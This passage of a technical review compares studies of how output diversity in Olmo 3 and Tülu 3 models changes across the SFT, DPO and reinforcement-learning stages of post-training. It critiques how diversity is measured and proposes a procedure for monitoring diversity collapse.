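A base model's diversity score therefore depends on the prompt. A study that uses the plain prompt could find a large loss of diversity at the first stage of post-training, while one that uses the chatbot opening could find almost none.

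The formatting of example answers in the prompt also affects how many usable answers a base model produces. Qiu and colleagues showed each base model three example answers, with or without their lists and bold type. Removing the formatting raised the share of unusable answers from 9% to 24% for Olmo 3 and from 9% to 18% for Llama 3.1. Less than 2% of answers from the final post-trained checkpoints were unusable. Qiu and colleagues therefore use the base models only as a loose reference and compare the later stages with each other.

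Kirk and colleagues' early study of RLHF also started after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They found that RLHF reduced both per-input and across-input diversity compared with SFT. The across-input result is more relevant to style. Because the comparison starts at SFT, it cannot show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues did include the base model. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which belong to three lines of training:

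- The Think line learns to reason step by step before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and DPO and RLVR follow.
- The Instruct line goes through the same three stages, but its SFT data come from more sources and contain no reasoning.
- The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards and amounts of training.

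Each checkpoint answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had 500 prompts, with 16 answers to each at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and scored only the final answers. They measured diversity in wording with EAD, and diversity in content with two scores computed from the same embeddings, mean pairwise cosine distance and the Vendi Score. The fourth measure used a classifier to judge whether sentences in two answers implied or contradicted each other. Its score is 0 if they imply each other, 1 if they are unrelated, and higher if they mostly contradict each other.

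Embedding distance changed as follows, as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the data. In their explanation, two teacher models write in a narrow range of ways, so a model trained on their answers narrows at once, and DPO has little diversity left to remove. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of broader data from the effect of retraining a collapsed model. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, and the 38% is what remained of that loss after retraining on broader data.

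The averages also conceal a difference between tasks. Five of the 15 are fairly open-ended: two sets of general instructions, story prompts, contested questions and real user requests. Averaging the published results separately for these five and the other ten gives:

| Tasks | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-ended tasks | −57 | −5 | −55 | −8 |
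| Ten other tasks | −65 | −4 | −29 | −31 |

On the open-ended tasks, both lines had lost most of their diversity by the end of SFT. The Instruct line's large loss of diversity during DPO comes mainly from summaries, mathematics, predicting what programs do, and factual questions. The two lines may agree on open-ended writing because they share a starting point, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from two separate training runs would be.

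RL-Zero's 93% had drawbacks. Its models solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model. A language model rated the RL-Zero models' stories about as good as the base model's. Three of the six variants also kept only about half of the base model's diversity on one of the instruction sets.

### Why the vocabulary score rose

The measures disagree most sharply on stories:

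| Checkpoint | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| RL-Zero, six models | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 |

A developer who monitored only EAD would have seen a large improvement at the stage where the stories became much more alike in content. They would not have noticed the problem from the logical measure either, since it fell only from 1.16 to 1.12 in the Think line.

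Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied wording to express nearly identical content. But the base model's low EAD could also come from repetition within each story. Suppose a model writes 16 unrelated stories, each repeating its own 20-word sentence 30 times. Only about 3% of the five-word runs would be distinct. A second model that tells one plot in 16 different wordings could score close to 100%. The second model would have a higher EAD even if the wording varied equally from story to story in both models.

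Several of the published results fit this explanation. Base models often loop at low temperatures, and the base model's EAD on stories was 0.36 at its recommended settings (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7), compared with 0.23 at the study's settings. Embedding distance changed much less, from 0.59 to 0.54. The base model's EAD was also lowest on the four tasks with the longest average answers across all the models, and a model has more chance to loop in a longer answer. But 0.36 is far below 0.80, so the lower temperature can explain only part of the rise. Computing EAD on equal lengths of text, and compressing each story separately to measure its internal repetition, would show how much of the rise is real.

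The two scores may not cover the same text. By default, the embedding model in this study processes only about the first 300 words of a story, and the stories averaged about 700. The fall in embedding distance may therefore mostly reflect openings that became more similar.

In the Think line, EAD was higher than in the base model on ten tasks and lower on five. On GSM8K it fell from 0.45 to 0.32, so an alarm based on wording would have detected the diversity collapse there.

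Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the answers more alike, by having the Think models skip the reasoning. Diversity rose slightly at most on 12 of the 15 tasks, but it rose clearly on summaries of Reddit posts and on both sets of news summaries, although they report that it did not recover on any task. On the Reddit summaries, the final model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. A judge preferred the Reddit ones to the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the regained variety may consist of mistakes.

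### Lost errors and narrower correct answers

A model's answers can become less diverse because it makes fewer errors or because its correct answers become more alike. To distinguish the two, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If the distance falls between checkpoints for all answers but not for the correct ones, the model lost diversity only by making fewer errors.

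On the instruction-following test IFEval, 83% of the fall in diversity persisted among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the MBPP programming problems and less than 10% on the HumanEval ones. These shares are approximate. The published averages for the base and final Think models imply about 65% for MBPP, so the result seems to depend on how the averages are taken. A prompt also counts only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, so the base model's average covers fewer problems, probably easier ones.

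On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers (about 8.5 out of 16) had a Vendi Score of 1.7, while the final Think model's (about 15 out of 16) had a score of 1.3. The Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of answers, so the real drop in diversity is probably larger than the difference between these scores. This drop makes sampling several answers less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

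Stories have no correct answer, so this method cannot show how much of their lost variety was incoherence. The judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's 97% of the time, which suggests that some of the lost variety was incoherence.

### Preferences already present in the base model

Fortier and colleagues began their stage comparison at SFT, with Olmo 3 and with Tülu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 Infinity-Chat prompts at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. These are the mean pairwise cosines under text-embedding-3-small, with the change at DPO also given as a fall in distance:

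| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Fall in distance at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 | 15% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 13% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 | 33% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 32% |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have already converged after SFT and that later stages add only modestly to the convergence. This fits Olmo but not Tülu, which lost about a third of its remaining diversity at DPO. Using the same embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.72 when they expressed different ideas. Tülu 8B's answers were no more alike than that after SFT. The comparison is rough because Schaeffer and colleagues' answers came from other models, but it casts doubt on whether Tülu had converged before DPO.

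Later training made answers more alike in general, but the prompts with the most similar answers stayed largely the same. The rank correlation between prompts from one stage to the next was 0.87 to 0.99.

To find out where the preferences come from, Fortier and colleagues returned to their small fine-tuning experiments and added a single example metaphor for each of five topics. When the example used the image the model already preferred, that image's average share of answers rose from 39% to 69%. When the example used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12% of answers, and the sandwich and other food images never became common. The effect of the preferred image was similar under three other sampling settings. Fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify what the base model is already likely to produce, at least when there is little new data.

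Real post-training uses millions of examples, and even here a few copies were enough to teach an odd metaphor. Post-training can also change the base model's preferred metaphor rather than strengthen it. Under the chatbot opening, the Olmo 3 7B base model usually compared time to a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints all compare it to a river.

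Whether SFT "causes" the collapse depends partly on definitions. A base model can imitate many kinds of text, some more predictable than others, and the chatbot opening selects a predictable kind. SFT makes the model write that way by default. Users lose variety either way, but the loss relative to the base model depends on which kind of text the researcher chose for comparison.

### Two models during post-training

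Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B at each training stage, using 263 prompts and at least 30 usable answers from each checkpoint. The average embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Their answers also became more similar in wording and sentence-by-sentence meaning. But the models increasingly differed in whether they used headers and in their opening and closing formulas. Their vocabulary richness moved apart at DPO and then closer again.

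Greater repetition within each model may explain much of the 32% fall at DPO, since the distance between two models includes the average distance within them. In Fortier and colleagues' results for the same two families, the distance within the smaller models fell by 25% on average at that stage. The two studies used different embedding models, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that the models' typical answers converged less than the 32% fall implies.

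The growing difference in openings between models could occur even if each model's own openings became less varied. Suppose that two models each begin half their answers with a formula such as "Certainly!" Two answers, from the same model or different ones, then have a 50% chance of differing in whether they use the formula. If training moves one model to 95% and the other to 5%, that chance rises to about 90% for answers from different models but falls below 10% for answers from the same model.

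### Why the studies point to different stages

The studies chose different starting points, comparisons and temperatures:

| Study | First checkpoint | Answers compared | Temperature | Largest fall found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Base | One model's | 0.6 | SFT |
| Fortier and colleagues | SFT | One model's | 1.0 | DPO |
| Qiu and colleagues | SFT | Two models' | 1.0 | DPO |

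A study whose first checkpoint is the SFT model can only detect diversity lost at later stages. This explains much of the apparent conflict, since SFT may remove the most diversity and DPO may still remove more than RLVR. The difference between Olmo and Tülu at DPO suggests that the training data also matter. The task matters too. *Mind the gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, and *Assessing diversity collapse in reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT reduced diversity in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues cite both papers.

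Sampling temperature can change the measured drop in diversity between checkpoints, even when the models stay the same. Suppose a base model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and training changes these to 80% and 20%. At temperature 1, the chance that two answers differ falls from 48% to 32%, a loss of a third. At 0.6, it falls from 45% to 16%, a loss of nearly two thirds. Karouzos and colleagues tested a higher temperature only on the base model, where it raised average embedding distance from 0.32 to 0.37. This shows their settings did not exaggerate the base model's diversity, but the later checkpoints might have recovered more diversity at temperature 1.

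### Has a loss of style been shown?

Diversity falls most when measured with content embeddings, which are a poor guide to style. The best evidence about wording comes from comparing post-trained checkpoints with each other, which avoids the problem of looping base-model text. In Karouzos and colleagues' Instruct line, reinforcement learning lowered EAD on all 15 tasks, mostly by 0.01 to 0.05. Fortier and colleagues found a similar change in Olmo 3 7B, whose Self-BLEU rose from 0.480 to 0.525 at RLVR while its embedding similarity hardly changed. The wording of answers to the same prompt therefore seems to have become slightly more uniform at this stage. Longer answers could also have contributed to these changes, since neither study cut the answers to equal length.

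Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced the variety of sentence structures. This is more direct evidence about style, but it compares only two points in training. Qiu and colleagues measured many features of form at every stage and found that the two models' layouts, openings and closings became distinctive during SFT, then changed unevenly afterwards. These results show a change in style, but a difference between models cannot show that either model's outputs became less varied.

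None of the three recent checkpoint studies applied a style embedding or authorship attribution to its checkpoints, although Qiu and colleagues tested StyleDistance on pairs of answers. Sun and colleagues' classifiers distinguished instruction-tuned models more easily than base models, but this could mean either that each model's outputs became more uniform or that the models became more different from one another.

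These studies provide good evidence that the content of outputs becomes less varied during post-training, and some evidence that wording becomes slightly less varied. They provide very little evidence about whether a model's overall style becomes more uniform from one checkpoint to the next.

### A monitoring procedure

The procedure below is a proposal based on these results. No study has yet tested it as a whole.

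1. Choose 200 open-ended prompts on varied subjects and 100 with checkable answers. Search the training data for them first, because a model may repeat memorized answers. Karouzos and colleagues did this by looking for shared runs of 13 words.
2. Sample 16 answers per prompt from every checkpoint, at temperature 1.0 and again at 0.6, with top-p fixed. This makes 4,800 answers per checkpoint at each temperature, about as many as Fortier and colleagues collected. Sample one checkpoint twice to see how much the scores vary by chance.
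3. Prompt the base model in at least three ways: with a plain opening, with ordinary examples and with unusual ones. Report its scores as a range, and use the first SFT checkpoint as the main reference for later stages.
4. Remove reasoning and unreadable or unfinished answers, and report how many each checkpoint lost. Compare equal numbers of answers per prompt. For tasks with a known solution, score the correct answers separately, using only prompts that both checkpoints solved at least twice.
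5. Measure content with embedding distance among the answers to each prompt, and have people or a tested language model count the ideas in a sample. Measure wording with EAD and Self-BLEU on answers cut to equal length, and check each answer separately for loops.
6. Measure style across prompts. Take one answer to each prompt, compute the average distance between style embeddings, and repeat with the other answers. Record the average and the spread of length, lists, headers, openings, closings and part-of-speech templates.

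Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts and a correlation of 0.9 from one checkpoint to the next, in line with the stable rankings that Fortier and colleagues found. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the average change is 0.15 × √(2 × 0.1) ÷ √200, or about 0.005. With a different set of prompts for each checkpoint, it would be 0.015.

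A reasonable alarm for content diversity would trigger when embedding distance falls by at least 20% at both temperatures, with a bootstrap interval across prompts that excludes zero and a matching fall in the number of ideas. The 20% threshold is a judgment, and applied to embedding distance alone it would have flagged Tülu's DPO stage but not Olmo's, where the fall was 13 to 15%. Small losses can add up across checkpoints, so each checkpoint also needs a comparison with the first SFT checkpoint.

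For style, the alarm should require a similar fall in the distance between style embeddings across prompts, along with less spread in at least two countable features. The 20% is even more tentative here, because there are no published checkpoint results to set it by. Other combinations call for a different reading:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Embedding distance falls and EAD rises | Narrower content, with fewer loops or more varied wording |
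| Distance falls among all answers but not among correct ones | Fewer errors |
| Self-BLEU rises at equal length and the number of ideas stays the same | More uniform wording |
| Average use of headers changes but style distance does not | A shift in style without a loss of variety |
| Two models' openings diverge while each model's become more uniform | Separate habits, with less variety in each model |

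Training a classifier to tell the outputs of two successive checkpoints apart would also help. High accuracy would show that the writing had changed, even if none of the chosen features captured the change. Comparing the distances among each checkpoint's own answers would then show whether the answers had become more alike.
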